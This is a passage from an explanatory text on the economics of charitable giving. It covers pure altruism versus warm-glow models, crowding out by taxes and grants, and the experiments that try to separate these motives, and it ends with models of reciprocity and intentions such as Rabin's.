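If p is 5%, this condition holds when at least 30 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, selfish players would therefore cooperate for at least the first 971, since seeing the other player cooperate never makes them less confident that they face a cooperator. Shorter games require a higher p. With ten rounds left, p must be above one in seven.

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Andreoni and Miller, 1993) tested this theory by varying whether participants could build a reputation and how likely they thought their opponent was to be altruistic. The results strongly supported the theory. But people also cooperated when they could not build a reputation, and in that group cooperation did not decline even after 200 single-shot rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are "altruistic types". They also found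 that participants' beliefs about the chance of meeting an altruist may have been about right, as the equilibrium requires.

Reputation and altruism are therefore complementary explanations. Selfish players can gain by imitating altruists only if others believe that altruists exist, and the results of single-shot games suggest that this belief is correct. It is less certain how common altruists are. Binmore and Shaked's rejoinder puts the defection rate in one-shot dilemmas at around 90% after about ten trials, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that cooperation among strangers is widespread. Even so, if the remaining 10% were cooperators of the kind in the example, no selfish player would be the first to defect while 15 or more rounds remained.

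## Modelling gifts with altruism and warm glow

When a food bank hands out meals, everyone who wants hungry people to be fed benefits, no matter who paid. Economists therefore first modelled charity as a public good that people supply voluntarily. Unlike the linear public goods game, their model has diminishing returns. Each additional dollar of the good is worth less to a donor than the last, so she gives only up to a point.

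Each donor has an income w, keeps x and gives g. She cares only about x and the total supply of the good, G. If other donors and the government supply an amount O, then

x + g = w and G = g + O.

Adding O to both sides of the first equation gives

x + G = w + O.

The donor acts as if she had a "social income" of w + O to divide between herself and the charity. An extra dollar of her own has the same effect on her choice as an extra dollar that someone else gives to the charity. Her only other constraint is that she cannot take money out of the charity, so G must be at least O.

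### Taxes and transfers that donors undo

Suppose the donor's utility is ln x + ln G, so she splits her social income equally between herself and the good. With an income of 100 and no other donors, she gives 50. The government then taxes her 10 and spends it on the good. Her income falls to 90 and O rises to 10, so her social income is still 100. She still wants 50 for herself and 50 for the good, so she cuts her gift to 40. Crowding out, the fall in her gift per dollar of government spending, is therefore 1, or complete.

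Donors undo transfers of income between them in the same way. If Ann and Bob both have these preferences and each has an income of 100, each gives 33.3. If 10 moves from Bob to Ann, she gives 10 more and he gives 10 less, so both consume the same amount as before. The giver in Becker's model of the family offsets transfers for the same reason.

Peter Warr established this neutrality result in the early 1980s. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that the model has a single equilibrium under very weak assumptions and that a small redistribution among donors leaves the supply of the good unchanged. The redistribution has to be small because nobody can cut a gift below zero. For the same reason, taxing people who give nothing does increase the supply.

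Douglas Bernheim and Kyle Bagwell extended the argument to cases where Ann and Bob give to different causes. A third person who gives to both causes can link them, and a chain of adjustments still undoes the transfer. With enough links between families, no tax, subsidy or transfer would affect anyone's consumption. They argued that such complete neutrality was not believable.

### Why almost nobody gives in a large economy

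Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found another implausible prediction: the share of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows. The textbook chapter *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* works through the case in which everyone has the same tastes. People with incomes below a threshold, w\*, then give nothing, while everyone above it gives away all their income beyond w\*, so all donors end up with the same consumption.

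With the log utility above, donors give until their own consumption equals G, so the threshold is G. Suppose 100 people have incomes of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. In equilibrium G is 87.3, and only the 13 richest people give. If there are instead 100 people at each income, G rises to 99.0, and only the 1% of people with an income of 100 give, contributing 0.99 each.

A population 100 times larger thus supplies only 13% more of the good. G can never exceed the highest income, because nobody would want to add to it beyond that point. The average gift therefore also falls towards zero as the population grows. Taxing the many non-donors to fund the good adds little to G. In the 100-person example, the 13 donors together cut their gifts by 93 cents for each dollar the government raises from everyone else.

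Actual giving looks very different. Most households give something every year, and Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, put the average in the United States at nearly 2% of income. Large organisations such as the American Red Cross and National Public Radio depend on gifts from the public. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, reviewed early field studies that put crowding out at only 5 to 28%. Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, points out that many people also divide small sums among several charities. A donor who cared only about results would give everything to the charity where a dollar did the most good, because a small gift would not change which charity that was.

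### Adding the gift itself

In Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, and the companion article Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, the donor's own gift counts separately:

U = U(x, G, g).

The gift enters the donor's utility twice, as part of G and as something only the donor enjoys, like a private good. EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow* distinguishes three cases. A pure altruist cares about x and G, an "egoistic" giver cares about x and g, and an impure altruist cares about all three. Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, Richard Steinberg and others had already proposed similar models.

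The log example extends easily. Let

U = ln x + m ln G + (1 − m) ln g,

where m is 1 for a pure altruist, 0 for a pure warm-glow giver and 0.5 for someone who weights the two motives equally. The donor again has an income of 100, and nobody else gives. After a tax of 10 that the government spends on the good, the donor with m = 0.5 chooses g so that the last dollar is worth as much given as kept:

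0.5/(g + 10) + 0.5/g = 1/(90 − g).

The solution is about 42.8. The last column of the table shows what happens if the 10 comes from outside and costs the donor nothing.

| Donor | Gift at first | After a tax of 10 spent on the good | After an outside grant of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist (m = 1) | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Equal weights (m = 0.5) | 50 | 42.8 | 47.7 |
| Pure warm glow (m = 0) | 50 | 45 | 50 |

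The pure warm-glow giver also gives less after the tax, although she doesn't care how much of the good there is. She gives half her income, and the tax reduces her income by 10, so her gift falls by 5. The outside grant doesn't change her income, so her gift stays at 50. Crowding out of 50% can therefore occur without any altruism.

### Measuring how altruistic a donor is

Andreoni's measure compares two responses. Let p be the amount by which G rises when the donor's own income rises by a dollar, and q the amount by which it rises when someone else gives a dollar more, after the donor has adjusted her gift in each case. His altruism coefficient is

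A = p/q.

For a pure altruist, either dollar adds one dollar to social income, so p equals q and A is 1. A pure warm-glow giver ignores other people's gifts, so q is 1 and A equals p, the share of an extra dollar that she gives away. In the example, A is 1 for the pure altruist, 2/3 for the donor with equal weights and 1/2 for the pure warm-glow giver. A is above zero even for someone with no altruism, because she still gives away part of any extra income.

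The same two numbers determine crowding out. A tax dollar spent on the good lowers her income by a dollar, which reduces G by p, and raises the amount others give by a dollar, which increases G by q. The total therefore rises by q − p, and her gift falls by

1 − (q − p).

With equal weights, p is 0.5 and q is 0.75, so she cuts her gift by 75 cents for the first dollar of tax. Over the whole $10 tax, she cuts it by an average of 72 cents per dollar, because crowding out falls as the government provides more.

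Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014) stress in *Why Do People Give?* that crowding out depends on how much others already give. If others give 100, the same tax of 10 reduces the equal-weights donor's gift by 4.6, but if they give 1,000, the gift falls by only 3.5. When a charity is already large, one person's gift barely changes what another dollar to it is worth, but the warm glow still depends on the size of that gift. The same person can therefore look almost purely altruistic towards a small cause and almost purely warm-glow towards a large one, so a single measurement of crowding out cannot show how strong each motive is.

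Warm glow also solves the problem of the large economy. The equal-weights donor with an income of 100 gives about 34 when others give 1,000 in total. She always gives at least a third of her income, however many others donate. A pure altruist with the same income stops giving once others give 100 in total.

Andreoni applied the same reasoning to bequests. If parents care only about what their children can consume, a tax cut paid for by government debt should have no effect, because the parents save it to cover their children's future taxes. Economists call this Ricardian equivalence. Parents who also enjoy leaving a bequest do not treat their own gift and the government's transfer as interchangeable, so they offset the policy only partly.

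### Transfers and subsidies

When several donors respond to one another, a small change in their incomes changes the total supply by

ΔG = c(A₁Δw₁ + A₂Δw₂ + … + AₙΔwₙ),

where c is between 0 and 1 and does not depend on whose income changes. If all the donors are pure altruists, every A is 1. Transfers among them then add up to zero, which is the neutrality result again. If they differ, moving money to the more altruistic donors increases the supply, as Andreoni concluded.

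Suppose Ann is now a pure altruist, Bob is a pure warm-glow giver, and each has an income of 100. Bob gives 50 and Ann gives 25. If 10 moves from Bob to Ann, he gives 45 and she gives 32.5, so total giving rises from 75 to 77.5. Bob cuts his gift by only half of what he lost. Ann gains 10 in income but Bob gives 5 less, so her social income rises by 5, and she uses half of that to increase the total.

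Moving money between Ann and Bob changes total giving because their values of A differ, not because they feel warm glow. If both were pure warm-glow givers who gave half their incomes, moving money between them would not change the total.

A tax on a donor works the other way round, raising the total by c(1 − A) per dollar spent on the good. Taxing Ann 10 leaves the total at 75, because she cuts her gift by 10. Taxing Bob 10 raises it to 77.5. A government that wants more of the good should therefore tax the less altruistic donors.

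Subsidies are also neutral among pure altruists if a fixed tax pays for them. Suppose the government collects a tax t from each donor, refunds a share s of every gift, and spends the rest on the good. A donor who gives g then pays t + (1 − s)g in total, and the good receives the sum of these payments. A pure altruist who understands this cares only about her total payment. If s rises, she adjusts her gift to keep that total the same.

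For a warm-glow giver, the subsidy makes giving cheaper, since each dollar of her own money now buys a gift of 1/(1 − s) dollars. The subsidy works better than direct spending only if this lower price leads her to spend more of her own money. With log utility, a pure warm-glow giver who has paid a tax of 10 spends another 45 of her own money on gifts at any rate of subsidy, so the good receives 55 whether the government spends the 10 directly or uses it to top up her gift.

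### Whether warm glow explains or relabels

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues argue that Andreoni built his model to produce incomplete crowding out, so further evidence of incomplete crowding out does little to confirm it. A sceptic could still say that "warm glow" is just a name for giving beyond what altruism predicts. The researchers instead tested a prediction that the model was not designed to make, that crowding out falls as others give more. Crowding out did fall in their experiment, which used real donations to a charity.

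Another problem is that the two motives can produce identical gifts. *Warm-Glow Giving and Freedom to be Selfish* (Evren and Minardi, 2011) compares the utility functions u(x) + G and u(x) + g. If u(x) is 50 ln x, both donors keep 50 and give away the rest, so a tax of 10 makes both cut their gifts by 10. Complete crowding out can therefore occur even without altruism. Andreoni avoids this case by assuming that people spend part of any extra income on themselves and part on gifts. The assumption is reasonable, but crowding out can't distinguish the two motives without it.

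Warm glow may also stand for several motives. Andreoni lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy, and other economists have added prestige and duty. Diamond replies that a single term for the gift is adequate for studying how taxes affect giving, although other questions would require modelling the psychology behind it. This is reasonable if the motives all respond to the size of the gift in the same way, but a single term is not adequate for judging whether donors are better off. Suppose a tax replaces some of their gifts and leaves everyone's consumption and the supply of the good they fund unchanged. A pure altruist is as well off as before, someone who enjoys giving is worse off, and someone who gave reluctantly to avoid guilt may be relieved.

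### Deriving warm glow from choices

Evren and Minardi propose a way to distinguish motives for giving by looking at which sets of options, or menus, people prefer. Suppose someone would give away $5 of her $10 if she were free to choose. A pure altruist is indifferent between having that choice and having to give the $5, because the outcome is the same. Someone who enjoys giving prefers to have the choice, because a gift she had to make would not give her a warm glow. Someone who gives out of guilt would rather not have the option of giving, because she could then keep the $10 with a clear conscience. David Dillenberger and Philipp Sadowski had modelled this last kind of person, who prefers smaller menus because she is ashamed of acting selfishly.

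Evren and Minardi start from six axioms about how a person ranks menus and prove that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if warm glow were part of her utility. In standard theory, combining two menus produces one that is exactly as good as one of the originals, because only the option she will choose matters. Evren and Minardi require this only when both menus contain the most selfish option available. Another axiom holds that if she values being able to turn down a selfish option, replacing it with an even more selfish one cannot make her worse off. The value of a menu is then the highest utility she can get from any efficient option in it, where the utility of each option is

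U(allocation, k − x).

Here k is the most she could have kept for herself and x is what she does keep, so k − x is her sacrifice. If the allocation stays the same, her utility never falls as the sacrifice grows. Without subsidies, the sacrifice is her gift, so Andreoni's utility function is a special case.

This is a better answer to the charge of relabelling, because a pure altruist would not pay to keep a selfish option she will not use. Evren and Minardi show how warm-glow preferences could affect ordinary saving. Parents save, then receive income support financed by a tax on their heir, and then leave a bequest. Suppose each extra dollar of savings reduces their support by 20 cents. Altruistic parents still value that dollar at a dollar, because the heir pays 20 cents less in tax. Warm-glow parents value it at 80 cents, the amount by which it increases what they can give. They save less,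 even though both kinds of parents would leave the same bequest out of the same savings.

The theory also suggests that a fine for acting selfishly can weaken the motive to give, because it reduces how much a donor could have kept and therefore how much she sacrifices. But the axioms tie warm glow to the sacrifice alone, so giving up $5 produces the same glow whether someone else receives $50 or $1. This seems unlikely for people who choose their charities with care.

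### Counting warm glow in social welfare

Economists who evaluate a policy usually add up people's utilities in some form. Suppose the government stops paying for a public good and private donors replace every dollar. The supply is unchanged, but the donors now enjoy a warm glow from giving. Diamond asks whether society has gained anything.

Whether warm glow counts towards welfare affects tax policy. In Diamond's model, the government wants to tax high earners without driving them into easier, lower-paid jobs. Subsidising their gifts helps, because a high earner who moved to an easier job would give less and so expect less of the public good. If warm glow does not count, the government should subsidise only the high earners' gifts. If it does, low earners' gifts may deserve a subsidy too, and when both groups receive one, the rates should be roughly equal. Diamond cautions that the model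 ignores the considerable cost of fundraising and is not a guide to policy.

The case for counting warm glow is that it is part of the preferences that determine what people do, which economists normally respect. Diamond gives several reasons for leaving it out. One is that people also get satisfaction from voting, campaigning and lobbying for public spending, so counting only the glow from donations would bias the analysis towards charity over government. Another is that warm glow depends heavily on context, and might disappear if donors realised that the government had cut a programme so that they could enjoy replacing it.

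The philosophical objection, which Diamond takes from Peter Hammond's work on altruism, is that including warm glow in social welfare counts one benefit twice. Social welfare already includes what the recipients gain, so if the donor is happy because they gain, her happiness reflects a benefit already in the total.

This objection is stronger against pure altruism than against warm glow. Warm glow is by definition separate from what the gift achieves, so it looks more like the pleasure a gardener takes in flowers that the neighbours also enjoy. Diamond notes that the same mathematics would describe an ordinary good of that kind, and that economists would then count the owner's pleasure. But he presumes that much of the glow comes from the benefit to others, and to that extent the objection holds.

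An economist who wants to count warm glow as part of welfare cannot calculate it from gifts alone. Subtracting a fixed amount from the warm-glow term does not change anyone's gift, because a gift depends only on how much the donor values giving one more dollar. A donor who gives to escape social pressure may therefore give the same amount as one who enjoys giving, but might have been happier if nobody had asked.

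## Separating warm glow from altruism in data

Altruism and warm glow can produce identical gifts, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change something that affects only one motive, such as how much money a charity receives from other sources.

### Donations and government grants

The oldest method is to check whether donations fall when the government gives a charity more money. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, followed 125 international relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. They chose these charities because American donors are unlikely to use the services they pay for, as they might with a local church or museum.

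A famine can increase both donations and government grants, which would hide any crowding out. Ribar and Wilhelm therefore compared each charity with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its leadership and in the need for its kind of work. As they added these controls, their estimate of crowding out rose from 2 to 13 cents per dollar of government money, and the data were consistent with at most 23 cents. When they used the previous year's grants instead, they found no significant crowding out. These estimates are far below the full dollar that pure altruism seems to predict, but the grants were not randomly assigned, and a burst of activity by a charity's staff could still have increased both grants and donations.

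Donors might also not respond to government grants because they don't know about them. Ribar and Wilhelm considered a pure altruist who earns $50,000, gives $1,000 and expects a government grant of $100. The standard deviation of the grant would have to be $369 for uncertainty to stop her from cutting her gift at all. She would then pay up to $71 to learn the actual amount of the grant, which she could find out by asking the charity.

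Charities also respond to grants by spending less on fundraising. In Ribar and Wilhelm's data, a dollar of fundraising brought in more than $8 over two years. At that rate, a charity that cut its fundraising by 10 cents for every dollar of grants would lose over 80 cents in donations, even if no donor had heard of the grant. Andreoni and Payne later estimated crowding out of about 73% in another panel of charities. According to *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (Tonin and Vlassopoulos, 2011), Andreoni and Payne attributed this mainly to reduced fundraising. A government needs to know the total effect, including changes in fundraising, to predict what its grant will achieve, but only the donors' own response is evidence about their motives. Ribar and Wilhelm's main estimates hold fundraising constant, so they come closer to measuring that response.

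Even a response of zero would not show that donors are indifferent to the recipients. If everyone who gives to a charity is like the donor in the previous section who has an income of 100 and gives equal weight to altruism and warm glow, an outside grant has the following effect.

| Number of donors | Fall in total gifts per dollar granted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25 cents |
| 10 | 6 cents |
| 100 | 0.7 cents |

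With more donors, more people can each offset part of the grant. But the charity is also larger, so another dollar for it matters less to each donor. Ribar and Wilhelm prove that the second effect outweighs the first for a wide class of utility functions, including the ones economists usually use. They conclude that altruism had almost no influence on the last dollar people gave, although donors may still have cared about the recipients.

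### Taxing people in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments involve no fundraising, and the experimenter decides who pays the tax. In a 1993 experiment, Andreoni put 108 students into groups of three and gave each student seven tokens per round. Self-interested players would each contribute three tokens, rather than none as in the linear public goods game, so they could offset a small tax by giving less. In the taxed version, two of each player's tokens went to the public good automatically. Complete crowding out would have left total contributions unchanged, but the average contribution, including the tax, rose from 2.78 tokens to 3.35. Crowding out was therefore 71.5% overall, and 84% in the last round before players changed groups.

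Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, point out that in 16% of untaxed choices, players gave less than two tokens, which taxed players could not do. Raising all these gifts to two tokens would lift the untaxed average to 3.03 and bring crowding out over the whole experiment to 84%.

They also object that Andreoni's test assumes players care only about their own earnings. Suppose instead that each player is a pure altruist, with no warm glow, who wants to maximise the lower of her own payoff and the average payoff of the other two. A group of such players could settle on three, four or five tokens each, with or without the tax. Differences between the two versions could therefore reflect which equilibrium each group reached.

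Bolton and Katok used a dictator game, where nobody has to guess what others will do. In one version the dictator started with $18 and the recipient with $2, and in the other they started with $15 and $5. A pure altruist who gives at least $3 in the first version should give exactly $3 less in the second.

Crowding out was 73.7%. The evidence that it was incomplete is thin, since it reached the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test that pooled two versions of the $15 treatment. The most common positive gift left both players with $10, which required $8 from players who started with $18 and $5 from those who started with $15. People who wanted an equal split behaved as pure altruism predicts, so the shortfall from complete crowding out came from everyone else.

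Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in a paper with the same title, kept these amounts but replaced the student recipient with a charity of the dictator's choice. Some participants learned only how much they and the charity had, while others learned that they had started with $20 and that a tax had taken $2 or $5 of it for the charity. Crowding out was complete when the experimenters mentioned the tax and absent when they did not.

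A pure altruist would have given the same amount under both descriptions, because the money was the same. Eckel and colleagues infer that their participants were warm-glow givers who, when they knew about the tax, felt they had already given. In Andreoni's model, by contrast, only a voluntary gift produces a warm glow. If Eckel and colleagues are right, complete crowding out is not evidence of altruism, since it can also occur when people count their taxes as gifts. Their interpretation could also help explain the small crowding-out effects in field data, because taxpayers rarely know which charities their taxes support.

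Other laboratory estimates of crowding out vary. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite one replication of Andreoni's experiment that found complete crowding out and another that found 67% or 96%, depending on the size of the tax.

### Measuring crowding out twice

Closer agreement between laboratories would not answer Ottoni-Wilhelm and his co-authors' objection that one measurement cannot separate the motives. In their model, a donor maximises

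U = (1 − r − s) ln x + r ln G + s ln g,

where r is the weight on the charity's total, G, and s is the weight on her own gift, g. Suppose she has $40, others give $10, and an experimenter finds crowding out of 80%. That fits a donor with r = 0.40 and s = 0.10, but also one with r = 0.35 and s = 0.35. It even fits a pure warm-glow giver with r = 0 and s = 0.80, who gives away 80% of her income.

The solution is to measure crowding out at two levels of giving by others, because only some of these donors would respond differently when others give more. This requires controlling everything the charity receives. The researchers worked with the American Red Cross to pair each of 85 students with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. The student could give money for books, a foundation added a fixed amount, and nobody else was buying books for the child. Each student made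 six choices with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one, chosen at random.

The table shows how much less students gave for each extra dollar from the foundation.

| | Foundation's gift rises from $4 to $10 | Foundation's gift rises from $28 to $34 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's money falls from $46 to $40 | 97 cents | 82 cents |
| Student's money stays at $40 | 64 cents | 42 cents |

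The first row corresponds to a tax. An experimenter using only the larger foundation gift would have rejected pure altruism, but one using only the smaller gift could not have. The evidence that crowding out fell as others gave more is stronger in the second row (p = 0.013) than in the first (p = 0.07).

Fitting the model to all six choices gave an r of 0.594 and an s of 0.021, so warm glow made up about 3% of the average student's combined weight on altruism and warm glow. Separate estimates for each student classified 37 as pure altruists, 33 as having both motives and 8 as pure warm-glow givers, while 7 could not be classified. The average of the individual warm-glow shares was higher, at 21%, because a minority of students cared about warm glow a great deal.

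This is the strongest evidence that altruism can be the main reason people give. However, altruism is especially likely when a child would otherwise get no books, and the researchers do not claim that donors to every charity have the same motives. The estimated weights also depend on the assumption that utility is logarithmic.

### Gifts that make no difference

Another approach is to make the gift pointless for anyone who cares only about the charity. Crumpler and Grossman, in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, gave each participant $10 or $15 and promised the same amount to a charity of the participant's choice. Participants could contribute from their own money, but the experimenters would then reduce their own contribution by the same amount, so the charity received the same total whatever the participant did.

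In Crumpler and Grossman's experiment, gifts did not increase the charity's income, so a pure altruist would give nothing. Among the 102 people who showed they understood this rule, 57% gave something, and the average gift was about 20% of their money. In similar experiments where gifts did increase the charity's income, people gave between 30% and 50%. Crumpler and Grossman conclude that warm glow motivates a substantial part of giving.

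Misunderstanding is a particular concern in this design, because confusion can only make an altruist give too much. In later sessions, the experimenters had participants work through an example just before deciding. There, 51% of participants gave something, compared with 77% in earlier sessions, but the average gift was about the same.

A more serious objection, which Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge, is that each dollar given saved the experimenters a dollar. Some participants may have given to help the experimenters, or to do what they seemed to expect.

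Tonin and Vlassopoulos asked people in Southampton how much of £10 they would give away in three situations. In the first, any gift went to the experimenters. In the second, it went to a charity that received the same total whatever people gave, as in Crumpler and Grossman's design. In the third, it increased what the charity received. People gave about as much to the experimenters as to the charity with the fixed total, so the fixed-total design may greatly overstate warm glow.

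The researchers therefore treated the fixed-total gifts as an upper estimate of warm glow and obtained a lower estimate from people who gave the experimenters nothing. Among participants who faced the fixed-total choice first, these estimates were 28% and 22% of the £10. Subtracting them from ordinary gifts left 20% to 26% for pure altruism, which suggests the two motives were about equally important.

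The subtraction is biased towards warm glow, though, because it attributes to warm glow money that either motive alone would have led the donor to give. The earlier donor, who has an income of 100 and weights the motives equally, gives 50 when she is the charity's only supporter and 33.3 when the charity's total is fixed. The method attributes the difference of 16.7, one third of her gift, to altruism and the other two thirds to warm glow.

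Tonin and Vlassopoulos also looked for warm glow by comparing people's earlier and later decisions. Only one of the three decisions, chosen at random, would count. An altruist should treat each decision as if it were the only one, because only one can help anybody. Someone who gives to feel generous may already feel that way after the first decision, and so give less later. People gave more in earlier decisions, although fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could have the same effect. If warm glow wears off in this way, the experiment with the children's books may have underestimated it, since each student made six decisions.

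### Watching the brain during a transfer

Brain imaging lets researchers look for a response to a charity's gains in people who give nothing themselves. In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while money moved between their accounts and a food bank's. Some transfers were mandatory, and the women could accept or reject the others.

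Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to rewards such as money and food, rose when the food bank gained from a mandatory transfer. A pure warm-glow giver should have no such response. Using only mandatory transfers that cost nobody anything, the researchers then compared each woman's response to money for the food bank with her response to money for herself. The ten women who responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own later agreed to 58% of the voluntary transfers that cost them money, compared with 31% for the other nine. This is good evidence of altruism, because the women's responses to money they had not given predicted how often they gave.

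The evidence for warm glow is weaker. Several reward areas were more active during voluntary transfers than during mandatory ones, and the women reported about 10% more satisfaction. This is partly because they could reject transfers they disliked, which they did in 55% of the cases where giving would have cost them money. A difference remained in some areas after the researchers adjusted for these rejections, but it may be because people enjoy making choices of any kind. Earlier studies had found more activity in the same areas when a reward depended on a person's own actions, even without a charity involved. The scans therefore cannot separate the pleasure of giving from the pleasure of being in control.

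### Working for someone else's benefit

Another test is to change how much a worker's effort earns her employer. Suppose a worker is paid a fixed amount per item, each item also earns her employer 30 cents, and her altruism weight θ is 0.1. If the employer's return doubles to 60 cents, her effort should rise as much as it would if her own pay rose by 3 cents per item. A worker whose warm glow does not depend on how much her help is worth would not change her effort.

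Stefano DellaVigna, John List, Ulrike Malmendier and Gautam Rao used this idea in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2022). They hired 446 people for a one-time job and varied both their pay and the employer's return. People worked substantially harder when their work benefited the employer at all, but the size of the benefit made little difference. This result counts against pure altruism and fits warm glow, but it also fits a social norm of doing a decent job for whoever is paying, which has little to do with the pleasure of giving.

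People can also choose between giving a charity time and giving it money. If someone can earn $20 an hour and her volunteering is worth $10 an hour to a charity, she would help it more by working for pay and donating the wages, so a pure altruist would never volunteer. Lilley and Slonim (2013), in *The Price of Warm Glow*, tested this by letting people divide both money and working time between themselves and a charity. The paid and voluntary work was the same task, preparing letters for posting.

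The experimenters also gave participants a certificate recording either the total value of their help to the charity or the time and money they had given up. Those whose certificates recorded their sacrifice chose less efficient ways of helping, and taxes crowded out less of their giving. They still gave more to the charity overall. The balance between the motives thus depended on what the experimenters emphasised. A charity may therefore have good reason not to tell its volunteers that their money would do more good than their time.

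### Why the designs disagree

Much of the gap between field and laboratory results comes from differences in the size of the charity. Under the average weights that Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimated, someone with $40 would give about $23 to buy books for a child who has only $4 from the foundation. The same person would give about $2 to a charity that already receives millions, and an outside grant to that charity would hardly change the gift. Ribar and Wilhelm could therefore find almost no crowding out even if donors were mostly altruistic. Some of the remaining difference may arise because donors don't know about the taxes that fund a grant, and some because grants arrive when donors are already giving more.

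Size does not explain the results of the fixed-total experiments. With those weights, a person whose gift made no difference to the charity would give away 5% of her money, but Crumpler and Grossman's participants gave about 20%. Kindness towards the experimenters probably explains part of the gap. Averaging across people may explain more of it, because a few people with a strong warm glow can raise the average gift in a fixed-total experiment while barely changing the weights that best describe the whole group.

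What counts as warm glow also differs between experiments. In a crowding-out test, it is whatever makes a person value her own gift more than an equal gift from someone else. It can include a wish to please the experimenter in a fixed-total test, the pleasure of choosing in a brain scan, and a sense of duty in a workplace experiment. These motives may differ in strength and in what affects them, so there is little reason to expect the same ratio of altruism to warm glow in every test.

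Pure altruism cannot explain everyone's behaviour, since many people give when their gift achieves nothing and change their gifts when only the description changes. Pure warm glow does not explain everyone's behaviour either, because the students gave less when a foundation bought a child more books, even though their own money had not changed. To predict how a grant will affect donations, an economist needs an estimate from a charity of similar size whose donors know a similar amount about its grant and the taxes that pay for it.

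## Deciding whether intentions, earned money or moral rules matter

Except for warm glow and Levine's model, in which players judge one another's character, the utility functions so far depend only on what each player ends up with. They imply that a person who faces the same payoffs makes the same choice, whatever happened beforehand. An experimenter can test this by keeping the payoffs fixed and changing who made an offer, what else they could have offered, or who earned the money.

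### One offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers in a small ultimatum game choose between two offers. One was always (8, 2), which gave the proposer 8 and the responder 2. An inequity-averse responder rejects this offer if 2 − 6α is below zero, that is, if α is above 1/3. The other offer, which varied between versions of the game, does not enter this calculation, so the same share of responders should reject (8, 2) in every version.

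| The proposer's other option | Responders who rejected (8, 2) |
|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 44% |
| None | 18% |
| (10, 0) | 9% |

The 18% who rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice can only have objected to the payoffs. More than twice as many rejected it when the proposer had chosen it over an equal split. Preferences that depend only on final payoffs cannot explain that increase.

Blount (1995) had earlier compared ordinary ultimatum offers with offers from a computer and from a third party with nothing to gain. According to Fehr and Schmidt, responders were willing to accept significantly less from the computer than from a proposer, but not from the third party. The second result is puzzling because a disinterested third party has no greedy intention for responders to punish. But the design had flaws. In two of the three treatments, people decided as both proposer and responder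 before learning their role. In one treatment, participants believed that proposers had made the offers, but the experimenters had made them, and everyone received a flat fee.

Theo Offerman avoided these problems in an experiment where responders could spend one unit to raise or lower the first mover's payoff by four. When the first mover had deliberately chosen to hurt them, 83% retaliated, compared with 17% when a random device had made the choice.

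Falk and his co-authors also ran an ultimatum game in which rejection could not narrow the gap between the players' payoffs. Rejecting (8, 2) took two units from each player, leaving 6 and 0, so inequity aversion predicts no rejections. The rejection rate was 19%, against 56% when rejection left both players with nothing. Roughly a third of ordinary rejections may therefore come from a wish to punish rather than to close the gap.

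### Rabin's kindness function

Matthew Rabin (1993) wrote the first precise model of reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness and hostility with hostility. He measured kindness by comparing what a player gives the other with what she could have given him. If she expects him to make a particular move, her own choices can leave him with anything from a lowest to a highest payoff. The fair payoff is halfway between the two, ignoring any outcome that is worse for both players than another available one. Her kindness is

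k = (his payoff − fair payoff)/(highest payoff − lowest payoff).

Suppose a proposer expects the responder to accept whatever he offers. If he could have offered (5, 5), the fair payoff for her is 3.5, so offering her 2 has a kindness of −1.5/3, or −1/2. If the alternative was (10, 0), the fair payoff is 1 and the same offer has a kindness of +1/2. With no alternative, kindness is zero by definition. Rejections in the table rise as kindness falls, though Rabin's model predicts none in the last two rows.

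In the form that Fehr and Charness use, a player's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ + ηk̃ⱼkᵢ,

where kᵢ is her kindness to him, k̃ⱼ is how kind she believes he is being to her, and η is the weight she puts on reciprocity. The product is positive if both are kind or both are unkind, so she gains by responding in the same spirit. To judge his kindness, she has to form a belief about what he expects her to do, because a move that helps her if she cooperates may hurt her if she doesn't. Standard game theory does not let utility depend on such beliefs. Rabin therefore used psychological game theory, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had developed for this purpose. In his "fairness equilibrium", each player's move is optimal and all the beliefs are correct.

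In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if both players expect cooperation, each can leave the other with 3 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Cooperating therefore has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting −1/2. If both expect defection, each can leave the other with 5 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and the kindness values are the same. A player's utility is then as follows:

| | Both expect cooperation | Both expect defection |
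|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 + η/4 | 0 − η/4 |
| She defects | 5 − η/4 | 1 + η/4 |

With Rabin's preferences, mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is one too if η is at least 4. Inequity aversion also gives two equilibria, but the models' predictions differ if an experimenter forces the first player to cooperate. Forced cooperation has a kindness of zero, so a second player with Rabin's preferences defects to earn more. An inequity-averse second player with a β above 0.4 still cooperates, because forcing the first player's move does not change the payoffs.

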